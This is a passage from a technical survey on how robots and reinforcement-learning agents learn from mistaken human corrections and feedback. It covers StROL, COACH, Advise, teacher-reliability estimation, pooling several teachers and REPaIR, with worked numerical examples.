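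In the user study, twelve people corrected a seven-jointed robot arm that was carrying a cup. The cup was too high in both tasks, and in one it was also tilted.

| What the robot had learned by the end | Only the height was wrong | Height and tilt were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overall match with the right weights | No significant difference | One-at-a-time better |
| Tilt of the cup | One-at-a-time better | One-at-a-time better |
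| Height above the table | All-at-once better | One-at-a-time better |

One-at-a-time learning also led to fewer updates in the wrong direction in both tasks, and participants reported less need to undo what the robot had learned. But how long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly between the rules, so the reduction in effort seen in the simulation did not clearly carry over to people.

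The participants knew which rule the robot was using and how it worked, so they might have corrected one thing at a time, such as the height and then the tilt, even though nobody told them to. None had used this robot before, though eleven of the twelve had technical backgrounds. People who don't know how the robot interprets a push might benefit less.

### When the robot picks the wrong feature

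The one-at-a-time rule fails if the accidental change is larger than the intended one, or if the teacher intended both changes. The table uses the same scale and learning rate as the cup example, and lists the table weight before the person weight.

| Effect of the push | What the person meant | All-at-once learns | One-at-a-time learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm lower, 4 cm nearer | Lower | 0.5, 0.2 | 0.5, 0 |
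| 4 cm lower, 10 cm nearer | Lower | 0.2, 0.5 | 0, 0.5 |
| 10 cm lower, 4 cm farther away | Lower and farther away | 0.5, −0.2 | 0.5, 0 |

In the second case, the one-at-a-time robot learns only from the accidental change, while the all-at-once robot also learns something about height. This could explain why one-at-a-time learning did worse on height when only the height was wrong, which surprised Losey and colleagues. People may often have tilted the cup more than they lowered it, as measured on the robot's scale, and the one-at-a-time robot would have learned nothing about height from those pushes.

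In the third case, the person has to push again to teach the second change. *StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) criticises the rule for slowing learning in this way. The delay may be worth accepting to reduce false lessons, since one-at-a-time learning did better in the user study when two features were wrong.

Trying to undo an accidental push can cause another error. Suppose the person moves the cup 4 cm back after the push in the first row. Under all-at-once learning, the weight on closeness to the person returns from 0.2 to 0. The one-at-a-time robot ignored the accident but treats the repair as a new instruction, so it sets that weight to −0.2 and starts to keep the cup away from the person.

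*Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li and Canberk, 2021) drops the assumption that each push is independent. The robot interprets a sequence of pushes together and allows for people giving up some immediate improvement for better performance later. In remote and in-person experiments, people were better able to convey what they wanted when the robot did this than when it treated pushes separately or waited for the final path.

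A robot can also draw a weaker conclusion from each push. Wang (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, assumes only that the corrected path is better than the one it replaced, which for the cup means

$$0.05\,\theta_{table} + 0.02\,\theta_{person} > 0$$

The true weights, 0.5 and 0, satisfy this condition. The weights 0.5 and −0.5 also satisfy it, and they describe someone who dislikes having the cup close but accepts it to get a lower path. The robot therefore doesn't have to conclude from the accident that the person wants the cup nearer. But one push rules out fewer possibilities, so the robot may need more pushes.

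Wang used 876 corrections from 120 people and also looked at what the robot did before each one. Comparing the corrected path with the planned one was most helpful for inferring the person's goal, while the earlier behaviour was useful for predicting when people would intervene. The earlier behaviour might also help to identify which changes were accidental. If the cup had been rising steadily before the push, the person was more likely to be correcting its height than its distance from them.

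### Robots that yield in only some directions

Another approach is to stop the push from changing everything at once. Hagenow and colleagues' operators correct the robot by moving a small three-axis device, much like a joystick, rather than by touching the robot. While the tool is in contact with a surface, two axes shift its position and the third changes how hard it presses, and the robot adds these corrections to its plan. The polishing worker could then redirect the tool without making it press harder, unless their hand drifted along the third axis.

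Hagenow and colleagues also suggest suppressing accidental corrections by allowing only small ones where earlier demonstrations of the task closely agreed. They warn that the demonstrations could be wrong or the task could change, so the operator may need a way to override the limit.

Robots that people push directly can also limit which parts of a movement a push changes. *MOMO* (2026) describes a robot that estimates the person's intention separately for each direction of movement and yields only in the relevant ones. In *ReDex* (2026), a robot hand lets selected fingers follow a person's push while the other fingers keep to the plan. These designs limit how much of the movement an accidental push affects, but a person can still bend the intended finger too far.

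To learn about an accidental change in force, the robot must also measure force. *Compliant Residual DAgger* (2025) uses a force sensor for this, along with a handle and a key that records when each correction starts and ends. The sensor readings would show that the polishing force had risen, but not whether the worker intended it.

### Commands that say "more" or "less"

Instead of pushing, a teacher can tell the agent to raise or lower one quantity. Celemin and Ruiz-del-Solar's method for this is COrrective Advice Communicated by Humans (COACH). The name *corrective-advice COACH* distinguishes it from Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, which has the same abbreviation but uses praise and punishment.

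The method suits actions made up of adjustable numbers, such as a car's steering and acceleration. For each number a, the teacher can send h = +1 for "more", −1 for "less" or 0 for no advice. The agent turns this into a target, using a fixed step k:

$$\text{target} = a + h\,k$$

After each correction, the agent adjusts its policy towards a target that is k above or below its current action. Suppose the steering value is 0.2, the right value is 0.5, and k is 0.3. A correct "more" gives a target of 0.5, while a wrong "less" gives −0.1. If the agent moves all the way to the wrong target, the next correct signal only brings it back to 0.2.

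The original method also varies how strongly the agent responds. *Learning Gaussian Policies from Corrective Human Feedback* (2019) explains that the agent keeps a prediction H of the teacher's advice in each state. Each signal h moves H a fraction β of the way towards h, and the size of the response is |H| plus a small constant. If the teacher keeps asking for "more", H approaches 1 and the response grows, but if the advice alternates, H stays near 0 and the response shrinks.

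How well this protects against a mistake depends on β. Suppose H has reached 1, the constant is 0.1, and the teacher sends one wrong "less". If β is 0.5, H falls to 0 and the agent takes only a tenth of a step in the wrong direction. If β is 0.1, H falls only to 0.8 and the agent takes nine tenths of a step. Because the step size depends on the magnitude of H, a slowly changing H makes the agent follow an isolated mistake almost as strongly as the correct advice before it.

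The original method trains each action dimension separately, so asking for more steering does not change the acceleration. This avoids the unintended changes that a physical push can cause, but the teacher can still correct the wrong dimension. If a car runs wide in a bend because it is too fast, a teacher might ask for more steering. The agent then changes a steering value that may have been correct and leaves the speed as it was.

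Pérez-Dattari, Celemin and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Learning with Corrective Feedback for Policies based on Deep Neural Networks*, deliberately linked some action dimensions, so that one correction changed two of them. In their car-racing game, "left" also reduced acceleration, and "forward" increased acceleration and reduced the brake. This helped human teachers, presumably because drivers often want both changes together. But a teacher who hits "left" instead of "forward" sends the car left, reduces the acceleration they meant to increase, and leaves the brake unchanged.

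The researchers also trained agents with a simulated teacher that sometimes sent wrong corrections. Agents that stored recent corrections and trained on them repeatedly learned more when 20% of the corrections were wrong than agents without this memory did when every correction was right. This seems to conflict with the Deep COACH experiments, where agents probably unlearned their tasks by training on stored mistakes after the feedback had stopped. One difference is that the memory in the Cart-Pole test held only the latest 200 corrections. At its settings, the simulated teacher would give about 2,000 in a long session, so new corrections kept pushing old mistakes out.

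Even a correction in the right direction can produce a wrong target. If the steering value is 0.4 and should be 0.5, "more" with a step of 0.3 gives a target of 0.7, which is further off than 0.4. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) criticises corrective-advice methods for treating such targets as optimal. It interprets each correction as a set of desired actions and combines the sets. In a simple version, "more" at 0.4 and "less" at 0.7 would leave only the values in between. But a strict version would be fragile with teachers who make mistakes, because one correction in the wrong direction could exclude the right action.

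### Training the update rule to expect bad pushes

StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning) keeps the all-at-once rule but adds a learned adjustment to it. It defines a useful push as one that brings the robot's weights closer to the true weights θ*:

$$\|\theta^* - \theta_{new}\|^2 < \|\theta^* - \theta_{old}\|^2$$

The push that lowers the cup by 10 cm and brings it 4 cm nearer passes this test under all-at-once learning, because the squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If the push lowers the cup by 4 cm and brings it 10 cm nearer, the squared error rises to 0.34.

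The robot can't apply the test while it works, because it doesn't know θ*. The designer supplies a *prior*, which describes the weights people are likely to have, and a model of how people push. Before anyone uses the robot, a program draws weights from the prior, simulates imperfect pushes for them, and trains a neural network to adjust the updates so that as many as possible pass the test. If the prior makes it common to want cups lower but rare to want them closer, the network can learn to remove the accidental 0.2. The adjustment can't be larger than the original update, which leaves people some room to teach unusual preferences.

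Mehta and colleagues tested StROL with 100 simulated people who corrected a robot arm's motion around a cup and a plate. They measured *regret*, which is how much worse the learned path scored than the best path when both were scored with the person's own weights. StROL had lower regret than all-at-once and one-at-a-time learning, even when the pushes were noisier than in training. When the prior was wrong, StROL did no better than the other two methods.

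Twelve people then used a real robot arm to compare StROL with one-at-a-time learning and with the method from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020), which ignores pushes its known features can't explain. Across three tasks, StROL needed less correction time and had lower regret than both. With the other methods, some people spent a long time correcting the robot and still got a poor result, and others gave up after a few pushes.

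StROL had an advantage in the comparison because its prior included the correct preferences for two of the three tasks. The test is fair for a factory robot if the designer knows what workers usually want, but it is weaker evidence for a household robot whose owners may want things the designer didn't expect. Mehta and colleagues report that even without a prior, StROL can beat the other methods if its model of how people push is accurate.

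### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

When someone pulls a robot's arm away from a laptop, they may also move it away from a cup and the table's edge, and make its path longer. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose that the robot replay the same motion while the person rearranges the scene, for example by moving the laptop, until the motion is acceptable. The arm's speed, posture and path stay the same, so they can't explain the correction.

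The FERRET system collects people's edits to a scene in extended reality, where they can move virtual objects around a virtual robot. One version describes the scene by the gripper's position relative to each object. With a single object, moving it left is equivalent to moving the gripper right. With several objects, moving the gripper changes its position relative to all of them, while moving one object, such as a laptop, changes only the gripper's position relative to that object.

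Ngui and colleagues tested a robot that needed to avoid a laptop but not the cup next to it. When they corrected the robot's arm, none of the models identified which object to avoid. When they moved the laptop instead, the model based on relative positions learned nearly the right area to avoid, but two models that learned the relations between objects on their own marked too wide an area.

Ngui and colleagues made all the corrections themselves and have not yet run a user study, so the results don't show how accurately other people would edit a scene. Edits can also have side effects. Moving the laptop away from the arm might bring it closer to a vase, and a robot that considers relations between objects could learn from that change too. Teachers also can't easily express a preference about the robot's own motion or force by moving objects. The polishing worker could slide the panel under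 the tool to cover the missed patch, but would still need another way to tell the robot how hard to press.

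## Estimating how far a teacher can be trusted

### What a wrong trust setting costs

Advise, the algorithm that counts praises minus punishments, needs a value for the consistency C before training starts. At C = 0.55, one "good" multiplies the odds that an action is right by only about 1.2. At C = 0.8 the factor is 4, and at C = 0.99 it is 99.

Suppose the gripper is one square west of the cup and Q-learning doesn't yet favour any of its five actions. The table shows the probability, under Advise's formula, that moving east is right after three correct praises or after one false "bad". The last column shows the average number of visits the gripper makes before it tries east again after the false "bad".

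| Assumed C | After three correct praises | After one false "bad" | Visits before the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 5.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.20 | 11 |
| 0.99 | above 0.9999 | 0.01 | 201 |

If the setting is too low, the agent wastes good feedback, since three correct praises barely change its behaviour. If it is too high, the agent copies the teacher's mistakes, and a single mistake keeps the gripper away from the right move for about 200 visits.

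*Policy Shaping* tested both mistakes in small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger, with a simulated teacher who judged half of the actions and was right 80% of the time. An agent that assumed C = 0.55 learned barely faster than one without a teacher. Surprisingly, an agent that assumed C = 1.0 learned faster than one with the correct setting. This may be because the games are small, so the same states recur often and correct signals soon outnumber wrong ones in most of them. A higher C then makes the agent act on the majority sooner. The paper still warns that too much trust can lead to a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare, and recommends using the closest overestimate of the true value.

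Overestimating C does more damage when the teacher is much worse than assumed. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* fixed the assumed value of C at 0.8 and gave the agent simulated teachers whose true consistency was 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 or 0.2. The agent did poorly whenever the assumed and true values differed.

### Trust inside a neural network

Advise counts signals separately for each state, which doesn't work when the agent almost never sees exactly the same state twice. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, train a neural network to estimate y, the probability that an action is right, and build C into the loss that the network minimises. For a "good" signal the loss is

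$$-\log\big[\,yC + (1-y)(1-C)\,\big]$$

With C = 1 this becomes −log y, a standard loss for yes-or-no labels. If the network is nearly sure that an action is wrong and the teacher presses "good", −log y is very large, and the network changes a lot to fit that one press. With C = 0.8 the loss can't exceed about 1.6, and a press that contradicts strong earlier evidence has little effect. If 80% of the signals for an action are "good", the standard loss moves y towards 0.8, but the modified loss moves it towards 1, because a teacher with C = 0.8 would praise a right action 80% of the time.

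Wei and colleagues tested their method, Deep Policy Shaping, on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target. They compared it with DQN-TAMER, which combines a predictor of the teacher's feedback with a deep Q-network (a neural-network version of Q-learning). DQN-TAMER has no setting for the teacher's consistency. The table shows total reward relative to a deep Q-network without a teacher, averaged over 100 random choices of the other settings.

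| Correct feedback | Deep Policy Shaping | DQN-TAMER |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +16% | +5% |
| 75% | +4% | +1% |
| 60% | −2% | −6% |

Only the 16% gain and the 6% loss differ significantly from learning without a teacher. When Wei and colleagues instead used the best of ten settings for each method, DQN-TAMER did slightly better than Deep Policy Shaping at 60%, though not significantly. The advantage of modelling C is therefore clearest when nobody can tune the other settings, which is usually the case with a human teacher. But the simulated feedback came with the exact value of C, which a designer would rarely know for a real person.

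### Learning one number per teacher

An agent could count how often a teacher was right if it knew the right actions, and knowing how often the teacher was right would make those actions easier to work out. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) estimate both together in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*. Their extension of Advise accepts feedback from several people and learns a value of C for each during training.

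The method, expectation-maximization, alternates between two steps. The agent first calculates P₁, the probability that an action is right, from the teacher's signals, the current value of C and what Q-learning has learned from the task reward. It then sets C to the share of signals it expects to be correct:

$$C = \frac{P_1 h^+ + (1-P_1)\,h^-}{h^+ + h^-}$$

Here h⁺ and h⁻ are the numbers of "good" and "bad" signals for the action. In a simplified case, the gripper can go only east or west, and the teacher has given east four "good" signals and one "bad". The calculation starts from C = 0.5, so at first P₁ depends only on Q-learning.

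| Probability of east from Q-learning | C after one round | C once it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.20 |

The same five feedback presses could come from a teacher who is right 80% of the time or one who is wrong 80% of the time, and the agent can only tell which from the task reward. When Q-learning has no preference between actions, the estimate of the teacher's accuracy stays at 0.5 and the agent ignores the teacher.

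The agent then averages these estimates over the state-action pairs it visits. It gives more weight to states where the teacher has given more signals and where the stored action values are larger in magnitude, which Yamagata and colleagues take as a sign that Q-learning is better informed. Magnitude is a rough guide, however. On the cup-grasping grid, every step gives a reward of -1, so the stored values grow in magnitude before the first successful grasp, although they contain no information about where the cup is. Yamagata and colleagues acknowledge that this measure needs work and is valid only if the values start at or near zero.

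They tested the method in a 5-by-5 Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers, whose consistencies ranged from 0.2 to 0.9 and who each judged a fifth of the actions. The agent learned faster than one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every teacher, and its estimates of the eight consistencies converged on the true values. In tests with one teacher at a time, a teacher who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time, because the agent learned to do the opposite of what the less accurate teacher recommended.

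*Active Query Selection*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, replaces the single estimate of C with a probability distribution, which should help when the agent has few signals. Suppose a teacher has been right three times out of three. A plain count gives C = 1, so Advise would treat the teacher's next signal as proof even if it was mistaken. A distribution that starts out uniform has an average of 0.8 after the same three signals. In tests with true values of C from 0.8 to 0.2, the agent performed well at every value using this method. When the designer knew that C was 0.8, skipping the estimation still worked slightly better.

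A single estimate of a teacher's reliability can also fail to show how the teacher errs. Suppose an agent already chooses the right action 80% of the time and the teacher praises everything. The teacher's consistency is then 0.8, and Advise would treat each "good" as strong evidence, although the praise carries no information. *Active Query Selection* notes that methods for combining labels from crowds often learn a confusion matrix for each person. For praise and punishment, this means separate error rates for right and wrong actions, which would show that this teacher praises both equally often.

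Yamagata and colleagues point out that a low estimate may be due to a fault in the task reward rather than a bad teacher. For example, the teacher who steers the gripper around a vase that the designer forgot would seem unreliable. If she disagreed with the reward on more than half of her signals, the agent would start doing the opposite of what she asked. Yamagata and colleagues therefore want a person to review the estimates and decide whether to replace the teacher or fix the reward.

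### When "good" means "close enough"

*Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) argues that people often praise an action because it is close to the best one. If someone wants a lamp at level 5 and the agent chooses level 6, it is reasonable for them to say "good", but an algorithm that expects praise only for the best action would treat that feedback as a mistake.

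Their algorithm, ABLUF, assumes that praise becomes less likely as the chosen action a gets further from the person's preferred action λ:

$$P(\text{good}) = \mu^{+} e^{-(a-\lambda)^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The probability of "bad" rises similarly with distance, to a maximum of about μ⁻, and the remaining probability is the chance that the teacher says nothing. σ is small for a strict teacher and large for a lenient one. For example, a teacher with σ = 1, μ⁺ = 0.9 and μ⁻ = 0.8 would respond as follows.

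| Distance from the preferred level | "Good" | "Bad" | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| 1 | 55% | 32% | 13% |
| 2 | 12% | 69% | 19% |
| 3 | 1% | 79% | 20% |

The agent is not given any of these numbers at the start. After each signal, it finds the preferred actions that best explain all the feedback so far, averaging over possible values of μ⁺ and μ⁻. It then adjusts σ to fit the person's pattern of praise and punishment.

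He et al. tested ABLUF with forty students, who trained a lamp with ten brightness levels to suit reading, watching videos and talking. Each student used ABLUF and three alternatives. The first, ISABL, assumes a fixed error rate of 10% and that only the best action is praised. The second, UCB, is a standard method for choosing between options with uncertain rewards, and it scored feedback as +1, 0 or −1. In the third, the students set the brightness themselves.

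| Method | Steps per situation | Accumulated squared distance from the preferred level |
|---|---|---|
| ABLUF | 5.96 | 13.33 |
| Students set the level | 7.85 | 17.75 |
| ISABL | 8.21 | 23.22 |
| UCB | 14.72 | 40.48 |

The differences between ABLUF and each alternative were statistically significant. The students did worse when they set the lamp themselves because they tended to overshoot, for instance by choosing a very dark level when the lamp was too bright. ABLUF also beat ISABL and UCB in a second study, where 40 people trained a virtual dog to catch rats.

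These are among the better results with human teachers, but they don't measure how often people were wrong. The lamp study took the level each student finally chose as the right one. ABLUF also differs from ISABL by both tolerating near misses and adapting to the person, and the studies with people can't separate the effects of these two changes. In simulations, versions of ABLUF with a badly chosen fixed σ did worse than the adaptive one, so the adaptation probably matters. The method also needs actions that lie on a scale, as brightness levels do, so it doesn't suit actions such as "east", "west" and "grasp".

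A fitted model helps only if people respond to similar behaviour in similar ways. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examined feedback from 50 people on three games, including bowling and hide-and-seek, and found that the same person often gave very different scores to nearly identical stretches of play. Random error, late responses and people raising their standards as the agent improves may all contribute to these differences, but an estimate of reliability would treat them all simply as unreliability.

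### Distrusting advice only in some states

A person who can't see the cup from one side of the table may give perfect advice everywhere else. With a single C, the agent trusts this person too much in the hidden squares and too little in the rest. Estimating trust separately for each state avoids this but leaves less evidence for each estimate. Even if the agent could check every signal, 400 signals from a teacher with C = 0.8 would give an overall estimate with a standard error of 0.02. The standard error would rise to 0.08 for each square if the signals were split evenly over 16 squares, and to 0.18 for each state-action pair if they were split evenly over 80 pairs.

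Scherf, Turan and Koert's *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* takes the state-by-state approach with an algorithm called LUNAA. The algorithm stores up to ten recent pieces of advice for each state and calculates three indicators, each between 0 and 1.

*Consistency* depends on how often the teacher has given the same advice in this state. If N_a of the last N pieces of advice named action a, the indicator is

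$$c = \max\left(0,\ \frac{2N_a}{N} - 1\right)$$

*Retrospective optimality* scores each piece of advice by the highest total reward the agent has earned in any episode where the teacher gave that advice in the same state. The agent rescales these scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Scherf and colleagues based this indicator on REPaIR, which checks praise and punishment against the task reward.

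*Behavioural cues* are signs of hesitation, such as a slow answer or a restless face.

Trust in the advice is the smallest of the three indicators, so one bad sign is enough to lower it. The agent also has a general confidence in its own policy, q, which rises from 0 to 1 during training. It follows the advice with probability

$$\min(\text{trust},\ 1-q)$$

and otherwise acts on what it has learned itself. The same rule applies when the teacher is silent and the agent falls back on stored advice.

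Suppose that at one square on the grid the arm hides the cup, and the teacher advises "west" eight times and "east" twice, when east is right. The consistency of "west" is 0.6. If the best episode with this advice scored 95 after a short detour, and the records range from −13 to 97, the retrospective optimality is 0.98. Without behavioural cues, trust is 0.6, and early in training the gripper follows the wrong advice about 60% of the time. If the teacher always said "west", trust would be 0.98. Comparing total rewards works well against a mistake that always ends in failure, but hardly helps against one that lowers the total by two points.

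Scherf and colleagues found the same weakness in a simulated grid with a goal worth +100 and fires worth −100. The simulated teacher gave correct advice in every state but one. When the wrong advice there varied at random, LUNAA using only consistency and retrospective optimality learned significantly faster than an agent without advice. It also beat a baseline that gradually lowers its trust in the teacher at the same rate in every state. When the wrong advice was always "up", LUNAA did no better than the baseline, and both learned more slowly than the agent without advice.

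Simulated behavioural cues solved this problem, but they were right 95% of the time. LUNAA could tolerate cues that made half of the correct advice look uncertain, but if half of the wrong advice looked certain, it learned more slowly than an agent without a teacher.

### Confident and wrong

Scherf and colleagues then asked 28 people to advise a robot that was sorting objects into boxes. The objects and the box labels were blue or orange, but the correct box depended on weight, which only the robot could measure. People gave good advice about moving to an object and grasping it, but much worse advice about which box to use. When the researchers replayed the advice to learning agents, LUNAA learned significantly faster than both the baseline and an agent without advice.

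This result looks better than the one from the simulation with consistently wrong advice, although people who sort by colour are also consistent. But the robot's states included the object's weight and not its colour, so if a person sent one heavy object to the blue box and the next to the orange box, the robot would have seen contradictory advice for the same state. The consistency indicator could therefore have detected a misconception that it would have missed if the robot had also recorded colour. The advice was also replayed, so it couldn't change in response to what the new agents did, whereas a live teacher's might.

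Hesitation is good evidence that a person is unsure, but a quick answer is poor evidence that the person is right. When participants never learned whether the robot had sorted correctly, they chose a box slightly faster than they chose other actions, with medians of 1.60 and 1.81 seconds, even though they were most often wrong about the box. Once participants could see the results, they took longer to choose a box than to choose other actions. In another task, participants knew that weight mattered but not where the limits between light, medium and heavy lay. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to place unfamiliar objects and 1.17 seconds to place familiar ones.

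Facial movement was less useful. The software read bearded faces poorly, so the researchers left out seven participants. For the rest, facial movement did not clearly separate certain from uncertain advice.

### Pooling several teachers

Suppose a teacher with C = 0.9 praises an action once and a teacher with C = 0.6 punishes it three times. A majority vote over the four signals calls the action bad. To weight the signals by reliability, multiply the probabilities of the observed signals, first assuming that the action is good and then that it is bad:

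$$\text{good: } 0.9 \times 0.4^3 = 0.0576 \qquad \text{bad: } 0.1 \times 0.6^3 = 0.0216$$

If the action was equally likely to be good or bad before any feedback, the probability that it is good is 0.0576/(0.0576 + 0.0216), or 0.73. The weaker teacher would have to punish the action six times to outweigh the other teacher's single praise. If the three punishments repeat one misjudgement, they should count as a single signal, which raises the probability to 0.86.

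Multiplying is important here because a simpler form of weighted voting, which adds the reliabilities, gives 0.9 for good and 1.8 for bad, so the weaker teacher still outvotes the stronger one. The table shows how often each method would be right with five teachers who each judge an action once, make independent errors and have known reliabilities.

| Consistency of the five teachers | Majority vote | Adding reliabilities | Multiplying probabilities |
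|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 for all | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 | 85% | 85% | 91% |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 | 79% | 87% | 94% |

Weighting makes no difference when all the teachers are equally good. In the second row, adding reliabilities always gives the majority's answer, because any three teachers outweigh the other two. Multiplying does best in the last row because it gets useful information from the teacher who is usually wrong.

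In practice, the agent must learn how reliable each teacher is as it goes. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) does this without any task reward. It records evidence α that a teacher has been right and β that the teacher has been wrong, and sets trust in that teacher to (α + 1)/(α + β + 2), so every teacher starts at 0.5. The uncertainty of this estimate is 2/(α + β + 2), which starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Multiplying is risky while the estimates are still poor, so the system combines the added-up vote with the multiplied probability, giving the vote a weight equal to the teachers' average uncertainty and the probability the rest.

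In the example with four signals, the trust values could come from α = 8 and β = 0 for the better teacher and α = 5 and β = 3 for the weaker one. The uncertainty is 0.2 for each teacher, so the probability that the action is good is 0.8 × 0.73 + 0.2 × 0.33, or about 0.65. The system accepts the praise and adds 0.30, the difference between 0.65 and 0.35, to the better teacher's α and the weaker teacher's β. Because the amount added is this difference, a clear verdict changes trust in the teachers more than a close one does.

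Guo and colleagues compared the mixture with majority voting, weighted voting by addition and pure multiplication. Fifty simulated teachers each answered about a tenth of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The researchers varied the teachers' average reliability from 0.51 to 1 and how much reliability differed between teachers. The mixture was the most accurate in almost every setting. Voting did slightly better only when all the teachers were equally reliable and right less than 75% of the time. The difference between the mixture and another method was statistically significant in only 487 of 900 pairwise comparisons.

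The system then trained an agent to cross a 10-by-10 grid with cliffs, using feedback from five simulated teachers in place of the task reward. When the teachers' average reliability was 0.7, the agent got about 90% of the way to the best solution by the paper's measure, compared with about 70% for an agent with one teacher. The system stores past feedback and asks about an action again only when its verdict is uncertain. For average reliabilities between 0.55 and 0.9, this worked better than asking all five teachers after every action. Asking every time needed around ten times as much feedback and sometimes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one.

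### When agreement proves nothing

Without a task reward, Guo and colleagues have to assume that more than half of the teachers do better than chance. Some such assumption is unavoidable. If two teachers with the same consistency C make independent errors, they agree with probability

$$C^2 + (1-C)^2$$

Two teachers agree with probability 0.82 whether both are right 90% of the time (C = 0.9) or wrong 90% of the time (C = 0.1). Adding more teachers doesn't help, because swapping "right" and "wrong" for all of them leaves the pattern of agreement unchanged. This identification problem comes from the same symmetry that kept the estimate of C at 0.5 when Q-learning had no preference.

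It is usually reasonable to assume that most ordinary, well-meaning teachers are right more often than not. This assumption is less safe when people judge under time pressure. In the valley experiment, the students who judged the car's last action were right only 48% of the time, so a system that made it could have learned to trust the less accurate students.

Outside evidence removes the need for the assumption. Yamagata and colleagues use the task reward as that evidence, and a designer could also test teachers on a few actions whose correct answers are known. If each teacher is right either 90% or 10% of the time, the designer needs only three such answers from a teacher to tell which with more than 95% confidence. If the alternatives are 60% and 40%, the designer needs nearly 70.

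Shared misconceptions are harder to deal with, because teachers can all be better than chance and still agree on a wrong answer. Suppose five teachers sit on the same side of the table and all misjudge the same 8 of the 80 state-action pairs. Each is right 90% of the time, but looks perfect because they always agree. Even if the system knew that C was 0.9, multiplying their probabilities would make it more than 99.99% sure of the wrong answer on those eight pairs. A sixth teacher who sits opposite and is always right would disagree with the others on the same eight pairs, and a system that learns trust from agreement would trust that teacher least.

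The sorting experiment could have produced this error. If several participants had voted on where to put a blue object, most might well have quickly chosen the blue box. People who see a task the same way are likely to make the same mistakes, so a designer would gain more from recruiting teachers who see it differently than from recruiting more of the same kind.

Test questions can expose a shared misconception only if they cover the states where it occurs. Ten questions drawn at random from the 80 pairs would include at least one of the eight misjudged pairs about two thirds of the time. Finding one would reveal that the teachers share a mistake, but the designer would still have to find the other seven.

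## Finding and repairing individual wrong signals

An agent may be able to estimate that its teacher is right 80% of the time without being able to identify which signals are wrong. If it could identify them, it could ignore or correct them. When the feedback is either praise or punishment, the agent can correct a wrong signal by reversing it. But if it mistakes a correct signal for a wrong one, reversing it introduces a new error.

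### Why repair needs outside evidence

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that sees only corrupted rewards can't tell the true reward from its reverse without some assumption about the corruption. For example, suppose each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and that over 100 steps in one world the best policy earns 80 and the worst earns 10. In a second world, every true reward is 1 minus its value in the first, but the agent observes the same rewards. The policy that earns 80 in the first world then earns 20 in the second, where the best policy earns 90, and the agent can't tell which world it is in.

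The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds. If it earns G in the first, it earns 100 − G in the second. The best possible totals are 80 and 90, so it falls short by 80 − G in the first world and by G − 10 in the second. These shortfalls add up to 70, so whatever the agent does, it falls short by at least 35 in one of the worlds.

Everitt and colleagues then assumed that designers could guarantee some states were free of corruption, such as those in the laboratory where they built the robot, and could limit how many other states were corrupt. Even under these assumptions, agents that tried to compensate for the corruption could do almost as badly as possible. Letting an agent also learn from another source, such as watching a person act, helped more and sometimes let it overcome systematic errors completely.

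A teacher's feedback raises the same problem, and repair methods differ mainly in where they get outside evidence. REPaIR uses the task reward, while CANDERE-COACH uses a few labels known to be correct.

### REPaIR: checking feedback against the score

REPaIR stands for Revision Estimation from Partially Incorrect Resources. During each episode, the agent records every state, action and piece of feedback. At the end, it looks at the total task reward. For each combination of state, action and feedback, it stores R_max, the highest total of any episode in which that combination occurred. Its trust in a "good" signal is then

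$$t = \frac{R_{max}(s,a,f) - \min R_{max}}{\max R_{max} - \min R_{max}}$$

where the minimum and maximum run over all the stored totals. For a "bad" signal, trust is 1 minus this fraction. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues reason that an action can't be catastrophic if it has been part of one of the best episodes so far.

Suppose the stored totals range from −60 to 90, and the teacher has punished an action that once occurred in an episode with a total of 85. The fraction is 145/150, or 0.97, so trust in the punishment is only 0.03. If the teacher had praised the action, trust in the praise would be 0.97.

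REPaIR keeps a signal if trust reaches an upper threshold, inverts it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it if trust is between the two. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues chose different thresholds for three learners. Two of the learners, control sharing and action biasing, used a TAMER model of the teacher.

| Learner | Inverts at or below | Keeps at or above |
|---|---|---|
| Control sharing | 0.05 | 0.85 |
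| Action biasing | 0 | 0.95 |
| Advise | 0.05 | 0.35 |

With control sharing or Advise, REPaIR would turn the punishment in the example into praise. With action biasing, it would discard it.

### Where the total misleads

It is hard to judge any single move from an episode's total reward. In the simulated task that Kessler Faulkner and colleagues used, the agent must put four objects in one bin and two in another, adding or removing one at a time, and then end the task. It earns +100 for ending with the right numbers, −10 for ending with the wrong ones and −1 for every other action, so the shortest solution earns 94.

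Suppose the agent puts a fifth object in the first bin and the teacher correctly presses "bad". The agent then takes the object out and finishes with 92 points. If the stored totals range from −60 to 94, trust in this punishment is 1 − 152/154, or about 0.01. With control sharing or Advise, REPaIR would turn the punishment into praise for overfilling the bin.

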